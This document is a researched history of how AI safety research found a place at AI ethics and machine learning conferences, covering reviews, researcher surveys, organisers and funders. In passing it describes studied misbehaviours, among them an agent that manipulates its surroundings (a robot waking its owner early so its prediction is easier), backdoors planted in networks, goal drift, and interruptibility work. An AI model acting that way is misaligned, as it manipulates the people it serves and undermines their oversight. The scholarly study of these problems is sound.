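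Some safety researchers kept publishing at AIES. The accepted papers for AIES 2019 include one by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield on what apparently "silly" social rules could contribute to AI alignment. But safety did not become a major part of the programme. In Madrid, authors presented 44 papers in the main auditorium, in sessions on topics such as bias, disability, the workplace and power. None of the titles mentions superintelligence, extinction or losing control of AI.

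The closest work appeared on posters, which the programme chairs said were no less prestigious than talks. One examined "goal drift" in agents built on language models, a problem related to the goal-system stability that Shane Legg had listed in Montréal. Others covered the philosophy of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and incidents involving AI agents.

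Yet Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria and a keynote speaker in Madrid, worried that safety was displacing ethics. She said that AI ethics had begun with abstract principles that had little effect, and that a later technical turn had shifted discussion of responsible AI "from ethics to safety, and from harm to risk". She feared that ethics might disappear from the debate. She was evidently talking about discussion elsewhere, since safety had hardly displaced ethics at AIES itself.

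The 2026 meeting took place in Malmö, Sweden, from 12 to 14 October. *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?* (Smith, 2026) lists six themes for the paper sessions: bias, work and education, law and accountability, health, auditing, and the effects of generative AI on vulnerable people. The keynotes were about human rights, public-sector governance, the limits of responsible AI, and lessons from computer security.

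The calls for papers show a similar balance. In 2017, three of the twelve suggested topics were value alignment, human-level AI and controlling AI. The topic list in AIES's 2026 call, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, has 30 entries, four of which mention alignment, control or safety, and it no longer includes human-level AI. One of the four includes scalable oversight, a term from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so the ethics conference had adopted some of the safety researchers' vocabulary. But AIES especially encourages papers "grounded in real-world AI deployments", which makes it a less obvious choice for work on AI systems that do not exist yet.

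Counts based on titles and topics probably understate the overlap, because AI agents are now in use and a study of them can serve both purposes. The proceedings (AAAI, 2026) include a paper on agents flooding government services with requests and two papers by former organisers of the "Aligned Artificial Intelligence" workshop. In one, David Krueger and colleagues interviewed experts about how far governments and companies can rely on evaluations of AI systems. In the other, Hadfield-Menell and two co-authors wrote about aligning AI with "the better you", which sounds like the problem of the walker who wants to avoid the doughnut shop.

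### Does a separate conference help?

The case for a separate conference is strongest for work that would not fit elsewhere. Main-track reviewers wanted new technical results, which a legal analysis or a set of interviews with radiologists rarely contains. AIES gave such work qualified reviewers and a recognised place to publish. AAAI (2026) calls AIES one of its flagship conferences, which should help authors when they apply for jobs. FAT*'s successor has grown to a similar size to AIES, with 812 submissions and 218 acceptances (FAccT, 2025), so demand for these venues is high.

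The objection to a separate conference is that it takes ethics and safety out of the main programme, where the people who build AI systems would come across them. This was hardly a problem in 2018, when AIES ran alongside the AAAI conference. David Abel of Brown University, whose notes are mostly about reinforcement learning, left a tutorial on learning algorithms and walked into the AIES session on governance. AIES has since separated from AAAI, so someone in Abel's position would have to make a separate trip to Madrid or Malmö to attend.

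The main AAAI programme still covered the subject after AIES began. At the AAAI conference that followed in New Orleans, Abel heard Cynthia Dwork speak on discrimination and Percy Liang on robustness to attack. He also attended talks on proving that a reinforcement learning agent is safe and on matching kidney donors to patients in line with human values. By 2024, according to Rossi, AAAI was asking everyone who submitted a paper to discuss its possible ethical implications, though such a discussion does not replace research on the problem.

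Carey's talk better illustrates a drawback of holding a separate conference. The work he criticised had appeared at NIPS and IJCAI, but he presented his objection at AIES. A machine learning researcher who followed only the main conferences could have read the off-switch theorems and missed his reply.

AIES has probably done more good than harm for research on ethics, because most of what it publishes would have struggled to pass main-track review. It has mattered less for long-term safety, because few safety researchers made it their main venue and the field's technical papers were already appearing at machine learning conferences.

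## How did reviewers and the wider field respond?

Reviewers at NIPS treated safety papers much like other technical work. They argued about proofs, novelty and experiments, and wrote almost nothing about long-term risk. Surveys are better evidence of what researchers thought about that risk. In 2016, about half of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, but most thought other problems in AI were more worth working on at the time.

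### What the NIPS reviewers wrote

NIPS published the anonymous reviews of papers it accepted. It published thirteen reviews of four safety papers, one from 2016 and three from 2017, and none mentions superintelligence, extinction or losing control of machines.

Reviewers gave the CIRL paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues a cool reception. Two of the four called the model novel and a third liked the general framework, but the fourth thought the paper's novelty and technical quality "doubtful". Two found the theorems straightforward or not very deep. The fourth also wrote that the proof that the two-player game reduces to a planning problem for one coordinator was "either wrong or not clear enough". Another reviewer wanted an experiment with real data.

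In the paper's main experiment, instructive demonstrations taught the robot more than expert ones. One reviewer asked whether this happened only because the robot saw a single demonstration. The question is fair because an expert who started from several different places would reveal more of the map, which might shrink the advantage of deliberate teaching.

The paper alludes to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and regretted it. One of the four reviewers suggested explaining the story because some readers might not know it, and none of the reviewers came closer than that to discussing machines with the wrong goals.

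*Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, was better received. One reviewer wrote that it offered "useful new perspectives on the value alignment problem", the only use of that term in the thirteen reviews. This reviewer recommended acceptance but asked for a test on something more realistic than toy problems. Another thought the topic highly relevant to NIPS but could not follow the central calculation. The method involves two sums, one over the formulas Alice might have written and one over the things she might have wanted, and the reviewer could not tell which one the paper was referring to. After the authors replied, the reviewer understood the calculation and changed the score. Rebuttals had rarely changed scores much at NIPS the year before. The committee chose the paper for a talk, which few accepted papers received.

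Opinion was most divided on learning from human preferences. One reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues called the problem important and predicted "a lot of attention from the community". The second dismissed the method as a trivial extension of earlier work. The third hesitated to accept the paper because they saw its main contribution as applying a known approach to harder tasks using neural networks.

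Two of the three reviewers were also puzzled that agents trained on comparisons sometimes beat agents trained on the true reward. In some of these runs, a program made the comparisons using the true reward, so they contained no extra information. The authors suggested that the learned reward was smoother and so easier to learn from, but the third reviewer found this explanation unsatisfying. The first reviewer suspected that people judge how promising a situation is as well as its immediate reward. That would fit the driving game, where people rewarded progress towards passing other cars, but it cannot explain the runs without people.

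The fourth paper, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), extended Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruption to groups of agents. In one version, the agents know when others have been interrupted and discard what they experienced at those moments. Two reviewers praised its example of self-driving cars, although one noted that cars of different brands might not exchange the necessary information. Another objected that the theory covered only agents that keep a table of separate estimates, and that the paper had no experiments. The most enthusiastic reviewer thought the paper addressed an important problem and wanted it published.

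Reviewers seem to have neither penalised nor credited papers for their long-term motive. Many of their comments are typical of specialists in neighbouring subjects such as game theory and inverse reinforcement learning, and the matching software would tend to send such papers to those specialists. But NIPS published reviews only for accepted papers, and a reviewer who thought the whole subject foolish would be easier to find among the reviews of rejected ones.

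### What researchers said in surveys

The first large survey to ask machine learning researchers about these questions ran in May and June 2016, ending a few days after the first reliability workshop. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015, and 352 (21 per cent) responded. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so often far fewer people answered any one question.

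The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median was 20 per cent for an extremely good outcome and 5 per cent for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction.

A second group of questions began with Stuart Russell's argument that a very advanced system may follow people's instructions exactly and still produce a result they never intended. Seventy per cent of respondents thought this problem was at least moderately important, and only 11 per cent said it was not a real problem. But 63 per cent thought it less valuable to work on now than other problems in the field, and about 8 per cent thought it more valuable. This is similar to Andrew Ng's position in Montréal, where he was content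 for others to do the work but did not think it urgent. Half also thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be right.

In the survey, 48 per cent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and 12 per cent wanted less. This is the easiest result for supporters of safety research to quote, but it is weaker than it looks. Only 167 people answered, so about 80 wanted more, and the margin of error is nearly 8 percentage points. The survey also defined safety research broadly, as any AI research aimed mainly at minimising risks instead of improving capabilities, so a respondent who cared only about self-driving car crashes could have wanted more of it.

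Later surveys in the series repeated most of the questions. The latest with published results appears to be the October 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). The survey had 2,778 respondents who had published in at least one of six venues, including AAAI and IJCAI.

| Question | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Want society to prioritise safety research more | 48% | 70% |
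| Think Russell's problem important, or among the field's most important | 39% | 54% |
| Think it harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2047 |

Support for more safety research had already reached 68 per cent in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot explain most of the rise. The workshops may have contributed, but so may new results in machine learning, wider public debate, and the arrival of many younger researchers at the conferences. The surveys cannot separate these causes. In 2023, respondents still did not generally think Russell's problem was more valuable to work on than other problems.

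The 2023 survey also tested whether the definition of safety research affected support for it. Half the respondents saw an additional example, about bias in AI, and their answers did not differ from those of the other half. This suggests that many respondents already had a broad idea of safety.

More recent evidence suggests greater concern. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In a 2023 survey, 35 per cent said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The figures are hard to compare because the surveys asked different questions and may have reached different people.

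### Who chose to answer?

Nearly four in five of the researchers contacted in 2016 did not respond. The true share who wanted more priority for safety could range from about 10 per cent, if no non-respondents wanted it, to about 89 per cent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the low response rate alone makes the true share very uncertain.

Grace and her co-authors tried to avoid attracting people with strong views by keeping the survey to about 12 minutes, paying respondents, and leaving its content and goals out of the invitation. They then looked up public information on 399 researchers who had not responded. They describe the differences in seniority and citations as small, which seems an understatement, since respondents had about 40 per cent fewer citations on average and had spent 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents. Neither citations nor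 seniority predicted when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence, so the differences may not have mattered much, but public information of this kind cannot show what the missing researchers thought about risk.

A forum reader raised the same objection to the 2023 survey, which had a response rate of 15 per cent. Commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the reader argued that many AI researchers are unconcerned about risk, may not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently from those who responded.

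Grace replied to such criticisms in the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the research group that runs the surveys. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", so an unconcerned researcher had little reason to avoid it. About 95 per cent of those who answered one question finished the survey, so few people quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Grace also found that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of machines more intelligent than people gave a median probability of 5 per cent for extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole group.

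This is good evidence against the suspicion that committed safety researchers produced the headline figure. But if people who have hardly considered the question give the same number as everyone else, 5 per cent may be a stock answer for something that seems unlikely but possible. Other surveys have found lower figures. In 2019, researchers who had published at the same two conferences gave a median of 2 per cent for an extremely bad outcome. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent.

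*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Its author believes the gap in knowledge influences how people assess the risk. The influence could also run the other way, since people who think the risk is negligible have little reason to read about it.

The surveys are good evidence that concern in 2016 extended beyond a few outsiders, although critics had sometimes implied otherwise. They are much less reliable as estimates of how many researchers held each opinion, and their probabilities are weak evidence of the actual size of the risk.

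### A president's address

The NIPS committee chose a symposium on societal impacts, which was one sign of official interest. Another came at AAAI's February 2016 conference in Phoenix, where Thomas Dietterich, the association's president from 2014 to 2016, gave his presidential address on reliability. The published version, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), mentions events as late as 2017, so it is not an exact record of the speech.

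Dietterich argued that AI was moving into uses where errors could kill people or do great financial damage. He listed self-driving cars, surgical robots, automated trading, power grids and autonomous weapons, and favoured a treaty banning offensive autonomous weapons. Systems for such uses would have to withstand operator mistakes, wrongly specified goals, cyberattacks, errors in their models of the world, and things those models left out. His example of a wrongly specified goal was a passenger telling a car to get to the airport as soon as possible. A car that took this literally might break the law and injure pedestrians.

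He also criticised optimisation, the standard way of designing AI systems, because it assumes the objective is correct. The best solution often lies at the edge of what the model allows, where the model is most likely to be wrong. His criticism is very close to MIRI's objection to maximizers.

One of the eight remedies he described is to guard against bad luck by maximising the average of the worst outcomes instead of the average of all outcomes. Suppose a plan has ten equally likely results, nine worth 10 and one worth −50. Its average is 4, so a planner that maximises the overall average prefers it to a safe plan that is always worth 3. A planner that considers only the worst tenth compares −50 with 3 and chooses the safe plan. Other researchers had proved that maximising the average of the worst fraction α gives the best plan against an adversary who can make any sequence of events up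 to 1/α times as likely. With α = 0.1, the adversary can make a one-in-ten disaster certain. Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, which she presented at a workshop of the same conference, rely on a similar limit of 1/q, but it applies to the agent's own choices.

Dietterich was most interested in what a system's designers have not thought of. His group at Oregon State University had trained a program to sort insects from streams into 54 groups. Real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species, and the program would put each of these into one of the groups too. When the researchers let it reject images it was unsure about, it still accepted 20 per cent of the unfamiliar objects and rejected 20 per cent of the insects it should have recognised. Later that year, the organisers of the NIPS reliability workshop called this problem "awareness".

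The address gave reliability more prominence than any workshop could, but it did not commit AAAI to anything, and Dietterich did not discuss superintelligence. It was also not independent of the other events, because he spoke in Montréal and co-organised the first reliability workshop. The Future of Life Institute partly funded the work. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, gives the recommended grant as $200,000 for a project on detecting and explaining anomalies. The address shows that a respected researcher could present wrongly specified goals to the whole field as a normal engineering problem.

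### Did authors have to disguise the long-term problem?

Reviewers accepted "The Off-Switch Game" and Orseau and Armstrong's paper on interruption, which both raise long-term concerns in their introductions. This counts against the strong claim, made by some people, that safety researchers had to present long-term problems as near-term reliability problems to publish.

Most authors put practical matters first. The abstract of the CIRL paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues refers only to systems that should "pose no unwarranted risks", while Bostrom appears in a citation. *Inverse Reward Design*, also by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uses the example of a designer who thinks about driving on clean roads and forgets about snow. Christiano and his co-authors begin with the difficulty of writing a reward function for household tasks, and cite Bostrom, Russell and "Concrete Problems in AI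 Safety" when discussing the mismatch between human values and an agent's objectives.

One explanation is that people who cared about the long term were being strategic about how the subject would look to others. The organisers of the reliability workshops invited papers on value learning but left the topic out of the conference's official description, and Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided extreme scenarios.

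The other explanation is that near-term and long-term safety work shared technical problems. A self-driving car that was never trained on snow and a superintelligence with a badly written goal can both fail because the designer left something out, but researchers can simulate only the car. The reviews also support this explanation. A reviewer of the CIRL paper complained that the first example did not appear until page 6 and asked for "important real-world scenarios". Authors who expected such comments had a good reason to begin with familiar examples, even if no reviewer was hostile to long-term concerns.

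Andrew Critch and David Krueger, who had each helped to organise one of these workshops, considered the question in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed at length the risk of AI destroying humanity, and suggested four reasons:

- Protecting humanity as a whole involves so many people, present and future, that it is a difficult aim for any single researcher.
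- Computer scientists had no custom of writing about the possible harms of their work in their papers.
- Most research relevant to extinction is also relevant to smaller problems, which are easier to explain.
- The idea first became popular through science fiction, and the press continued to illustrate it that way.

The third reason fits the view that the content was shared, and the fourth makes caution about appearances understandable. The second does not depend on strategy, since an author who leaves out all social consequences will leave out this one too. Critch and Krueger offered these as possible explanations and did not test them. Both motives were probably at work, often in the same paper. Shared content made the strategy easy because authors could emphasise practical uses without saying anything false.

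Rejected papers would provide a better test, especially if authors had submitted the same result with and without mentioning its long-term motive. The conferences did not publish their rejections, and there seems to be no public list of rejected workshop proposals. NIPS rejected more than three papers for every one it accepted in 2016, so even sympathetic reviewers would have rejected some safety papers. It is unknown how many were rejected, or whether their subject was a factor.

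## Who organised and paid for these events?

At least fifteen researchers had formal roles in two or more of the ethics and reliability events held between January 2015 and February 2018. At least one of two funders, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy (a US grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving), supported every event with a known sponsor. Few of the sums are public, and the known ones are small. Both funders spent far more on research grants, and several of the organisers received such grants.

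### The organisers

| Person | Position at the time | Roles | Grant from the Future of Life Institute, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adrian Weller | Senior research associate, Cambridge | Co-organised the NIPS 2015 symposium and all three reliability workshops | $50,000 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Doctoral student, Stanford | Co-organised all three reliability workshops and the NIPS 2017 alignment workshop | $88,050, for a summer programme |
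| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Doctoral student, Berkeley | Co-organised the NIPS 2016, ICML 2017 and NIPS 2017 workshops | None |
| David Duvenaud | Researcher, Toronto | Co-organised the NIPS 2016 and NIPS 2017 workshops | None |
| Percy Liang | Assistant professor, Stanford | Co-organised the ICML 2016 and NIPS 2016 workshops | $255,160 |
| Toby Walsh | Professor, UNSW | Edited the AAAI-15 papers, chaired the AAAI-16 and AAAI-17 workshops, AIES programme committee | None |
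| Stuart Russell | Professor, Berkeley, and textbook author | Co-edited the AAAI-16 papers, IJCAI-16 and AIES programme committees | $342,727 |
| Francesca Rossi | Professor, Padova, and researcher at IBM | IJCAI-16 programme committee, AIES programme chair and steering committee | $275,000 |
| Vincent Conitzer | Professor, Duke | IJCAI-16 and AIES programme committees, AIES steering committee | $200,000 |
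| Bart Selman | Professor, Cornell, and co-chair of the 2009 AAAI panel | IJCAI-16 and AIES programme committees | $24,950 |
| Paula Boddington | Researcher, Oxford | Co-organised the IJCAI-16 and AAAI-17 workshops, AIES programme committee | None |
| Benjamin Kuipers | Professor, Michigan | Co-edited the AAAI-16 papers, co-organised the AAAI-17 workshop, AIES programme committee | None |
| Sven Koenig | Professor, Southern California, and programme co-chair of AAAI-15 | Co-edited the AAAI-16 papers, AIES programme and steering committees | None |
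| Judy Goldsmith | Professor, Kentucky | Co-organised the AAAI-17 workshop, AIES programme committee | None |
| Joanna Bryson | Researcher, Bath | IJCAI-16 programme committee, co-organised the AAAI-17 workshop | None |

The grant figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), which lists only the lead applicant for each project, so someone with "None" in the last column may have worked on another person's grant. Boddington, for example, organised the IJCAI workshop with Michael Wooldridge, who had a $125,000 grant to work on a code of ethics for AI research.

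The organisers in the table fall into two groups. Those who ran the ethics workshops were mostly senior researchers from AAAI and IJCAI, and most of them later helped with AIES. Younger machine learning researchers ran most of the reliability workshops at ICML and NIPS. Nobody in the table had an organising role in both groups, but two people outside it did. Richard Mallah and Viktoriya Krakovna both belonged to the Future of Life Institute and had helped with the NIPS symposium. Mallah, a volunteer with a full-time job at a software company, also sat on the organising committee in Phoenix, and Krakovna later joined the AIES programme committee.

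The two MIRI researchers who co-organised the ICML 2016 workshop, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, did not organise the one at NIPS that December. Steinhardt gave no reason for the change in his call for papers, and nobody involved seems to have explained it publicly. Thomas Dietterich also stopped being an organiser then, and the organisers changed again for each later workshop, so the lists are not evidence of a decision about MIRI.

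### The sponsors

| Event | Known backers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2015 symposium, Algorithms Among Us | Future of Life Institute | Not published |
| IJCAI-16 workshop, Ethics for Artificial Intelligence | Future of Life Institute | Not published |
| NIPS 2016 workshop, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | Open Philanthropy, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Not published |
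| NIPS 2017 workshop, Machine Learning and Computer Security | Open Philanthropy | $6,771 |
| AIES 2018 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, DeepMind Ethics & Society, Future of Life Institute, IBM Research AI, PricewaterhouseCoopers, Tulane University | Not published |

The Future of Life Institute's accounts show that it spent $2.9 million in 2015, of which 5 per cent, or about $145,000, went on conferences. Most of this paid for its own meeting in Puerto Rico in January. If the institute counted its support for the 2015 symposium as conference spending, less than about $73,000 was left for the symposium and any other conferences.

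At IJCAI the institute's money paid for bursaries. The University of Oxford described these as "additional funds", perhaps because Wooldridge already had his grant, and said they enabled people to attend who otherwise could not have. AIES gave free registration and a travel grant to 20 of the 65 students who applied, while DeepMind and Tulane each paid for a reception.

The only public figure is for Open Philanthropy's grant to Stanford University for the security workshop, and it is reported as two different amounts. Open Philanthropy lists $6,771 and notes that it updated the amount in June 2020. Good Ventures, the foundation that created Open Philanthropy with the charity evaluator GiveWell, still lists $2,539. The smaller figure is probably the original, but neither organisation has explained the increase.

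Later grants suggest that $6,771 was not unusually low. Open Philanthropy gave $3,500 for best-paper awards at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations, then $3,000 for a workshop on security and safety at the same conference. In 2020 it gave Smitha Milli $370 for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Two of these workshops were online, with no travel to pay for, so they are imperfect comparisons. Good Ventures' *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop* records $12,545 for a meeting in Vancouver in 2025.

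Separate events cost much more, largely because a conference already provides its workshops with rooms, a registration desk and most of the audience. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants included $69,000 for a one-day summit in Washington on AI and work. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $166,500 for a two-day alignment workshop just before NeurIPS, about 25 times as much as it had given the security workshop.

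### The research grants

Far more money went to research than to events. In 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. About 300 applicants asked for $105 million in total, and the institute chose 37. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the awards at $6.5 million. Its annual report gives $7.1 million, but the individual grants listed there add up to about $6.7 million. More than four-fifths of the money went to people at universities, including $1.5 million for a research centre under Nick Bostrom at Oxford. Two projects at MIRI received just under $300,000.

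These grants were closely connected with the events:

- Mallah put together the afternoon of talks by the institute's grant recipients in Phoenix, according to *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program*. All six people announced for the closing panel also had grants, worth $1.35 million in total.
- Four of the six organisers of the ICML 2016 reliability workshop had grants from the institute. The other two were Critch and Taylor, whose employer had one.
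- Five of the ten members of the IJCAI-16 programme committee had grants.
- Before the NIPS 2015 symposium, Conn announced that the call for posters would also go to the institute's grant recipients.

Open Philanthropy was also close to the people it supported. Its *Jacob Steinhardt, Graduate Student in Artificial Intelligence, Stanford University* (2015) identifies Steinhardt as the organisation's science advisor, a year before it sponsored a workshop he organised. When Amodei and colleagues released "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in June 2016, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote that four of them were "friends and technical advisors". In May 2017, five months after Liang co-organised the Barcelona workshop, Open Philanthropy awarded Stanford $1,337,600 over four years for research by Liang and three graduate students.

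### Did funders build the field from outside?

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy have studied how people in AI safety produce and spread their ideas. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) argues that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. They include effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and people who study threats to humanity's survival. In the paper's account, recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other, with the help of large donations. Readers therefore need to understand this culture to judge the claims that come out of it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* takes up the argument and describes the same culture as driving much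 of today's research and policymaking.

Ahmed and colleagues examined online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They did not focus on conference workshops, and their main example of a large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, dates from 2022. But the criticism can be extended to the events of 2015–2017, because the funders openly wanted to build a field. In its 2016 case for working on AI risk, Open Philanthropy observed that few people at the organisations concerned with this risk had much experience in mainstream AI research. It wanted leading AI researchers to take leading roles, and thought their field gave them little incentive to do so. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* lists "further establishing AI safety research as a field" as one goal. CSER wrote that regular workshops "embed safety in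 the wider field".

Steinhardt advised a funder, helped to write a list of research problems, and then organised a workshop on those problems with the funder's money. There is no sign that he did anything improper, and in a field this small the funders had few other people to ask. But a workshop organised this way is weak evidence that researchers outside the network found the problems important, even though it can look like independent agreement.

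Several of the people involved held senior positions in the field, so the claim that the pressure came from outside AI is harder to defend. Dietterich was president of AAAI, and Rossi and Wooldridge had each been chosen as president of IJCAI. Michael Osborne, who co-organised the 2015 symposium, had been an area chair at NIPS the year before. Selman had co-chaired AAAI's panel on long-term futures in 2009, five years before the Future of Life Institute existed. Several of them also worked together in the profession's societies. Dietterich, Rossi, Russell and Walsh were among the researchers who wrote *Who Speaks for AI?* (Eaton, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), an article in the newsletter of ACM's AI group.

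The institute also took credit for more than it can have caused. Its annual report lists the first AAAI ethics workshop among the developments that came "as a result of" its Puerto Rico meeting, open letters and grants. But the workshop took place on 25 January 2015, the same month as the meeting, and at least one of its papers had existed since October 2014. The institute did not announce its grants until July. Walsh, who edited the workshop's papers, later worked with the institute on an open letter against autonomous weapons, though he was not among its lead grant recipients. He argued in Phoenix that a singularity might never happen.

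Established researchers could still have been influenced by money. A list of grant recipients does not show whether a grant rewarded an existing interest or created a new one. Many of the funded projects were on subjects that researchers had studied long before 2015, such as software verification and anomaly detection. In those cases, the grants may have changed how people described their work more than what they did.

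Organisers could probably have found the few thousand dollars a workshop cost elsewhere, which is a good answer to the criticism that the events existed only because rich donors paid for them. Steinhardt named no sponsor in the call for papers for the ICML 2016 workshop. The low cost does not answer the broader criticism that funders shaped the field. The grant to Liang's group would have paid for nearly 200 workshops at $6,771 each, so if funders did shape the field, they did it mostly by paying for research.

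Open Philanthropy's account of that grant suggests that it did not dictate the research. It disagreed with Liang about which problems were most promising but left his choice of topics fairly open. It also recorded that he had once persuaded its programme officer that a line of work the officer had doubted was valuable. Liang planned to spend only about a fifth of his research time on the project. However, this account comes from the funder, which chose Liang partly because it was confident that he shared its "interests and values".

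The programmes are more direct evidence of the sponsors' influence, and that evidence varies by event. The criticism applies fully to the afternoon that Mallah put together in Phoenix. At the NIPS 2015 symposium, at least five of the thirteen speakers had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, advised it or volunteered for it, but Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, the best-known sceptics, each sat on two of the three panels. At AIES, two of the six sponsors were concerned with extreme risks, but only one of the 32 talks was clearly about long-term safety.

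More recently, safety researchers have faced nearly the opposite complaint, that they are too insular. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, which let them escape academia's problems but perhaps lost them some of its strengths. By that standard, the workshops of 2015–2017 were a useful exception, because they put safety researchers in front of people who had no reason to agree with them.

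### Who was in the audience?

No list of attendees seems to be public for any of these workshops. The surviving programmes list speakers, organisers and reviewers. These people were all selected, so the programmes make the attendees as a whole look more closely connected than they were.

A full list of attendees would help settle part of the argument, because anyone could compare it with the lists of grant recipients and organisers and count how many attendees came from outside the network. The bursaries would complicate the count at IJCAI, since some people were there only because a sponsor had paid. At NIPS, a list of registrations would be little help in working out who attended any one workshop, because people could move between the many held on the same day. Even a full list would not show whether attendees agreed with the speakers.

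## Did the events give long-term safety a lasting place in peer review?

AI safety now has a lasting place at the main AI conferences, but the events of 2015–2017 probably caused only a small part of its growth. Three leading machine learning conferences accepted nine safety papers in total in 2019, and two of them accepted 999 in 2026. Most of the increase came after 2022, as language models became much more capable, and most of the papers came from people with no known link to the field's established organisations. The early events had more effect on who runs the new venues.

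### Workshops after 2017

The safety workshops spread to more conferences. One of them, SafeAI, met at the AAAI conference in Honolulu on 27 January 2019, with 22 papers, according to CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019). The programme in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* includes an invited talk by Peter Eckersley on why a generally intelligent AI "should not have a utility function", a subject that would have suited MIRI's talks in Phoenix. A team at IBM won the best-paper award for a way to detect "backdoors", hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a neural network.

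Several of the same people ran a similar workshop at IJCAI in Macao that August. CEUR-WS's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) lists editors from the technology company Thales and France's atomic energy commission, alongside Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute. The sessions covered self-driving cars as well as value alignment. These workshops still brought engineers and safety researchers together, which the NIPS organisers had largely stopped doing in Long Beach.

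The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) held a workshop on safe machine learning in New Orleans in May 2019, which about 100 people attended. ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* lists eight organisers, including Krakovna and Adrian Weller, and four of the eight worked at DeepMind. Of the 35 accepted papers, Krakovna classed only five as long-term safety or value alignment, while 14 were about adversarial examples. In one of the five, David Krueger and colleagues studied agents that change their circumstances to make a task easier. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee might wake the owner early to make the prediction easier. Panellists cautioned that solutions to near-term problems might not work even for similar long-term ones.

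Workshop places have since become scarce. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals for its December meetings in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, and ICML accepted 44 of 247 (Neu and Paquette, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*). With acceptance rates of 22 and 18 per cent, getting a workshop accepted is now about as hard as getting a paper into the main track. The accepted workshops cover subjects including the safety of AI agents, mechanistic interpretability, technical AI governance, and pluralistic alignment, which aims to serve people whose values differ. None of the 146 workshop titles mentions superintelligence or losing control of AI.

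Safety researchers also hold separate meetings timed around the conferences. FAR.AI held the *San Diego Alignment Workshop* immediately before NeurIPS 2025, with people from OpenAI and Anthropic on the programme committee, and the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* on the day before ICML's main programme began. The Seoul meeting was openly about the risks of artificial general intelligence. Because such meetings don't need a conference committee's approval, they are evidence of demand for the subject but not of acceptance by the conferences. *Human-AI Alignment* (2025), a tutorial in NeurIPS's own programme, is better evidence of acceptance. One of its four parts was on "AI Safety & Extreme Risks", and its speakers included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

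### An alignment track at AAAI

AAAI gave safety its most formal place in peer review. Its *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* announced a new track for the 2023 conference, alongside the main one. The topics listed were mostly from verification and control engineering (AAAI, 2022), and none of the three chairs had organised a safety workshop in 2015–2017. AAAI broadened the track's name to "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI" in 2024 and replaced it with a track on AI alignment in 2025.

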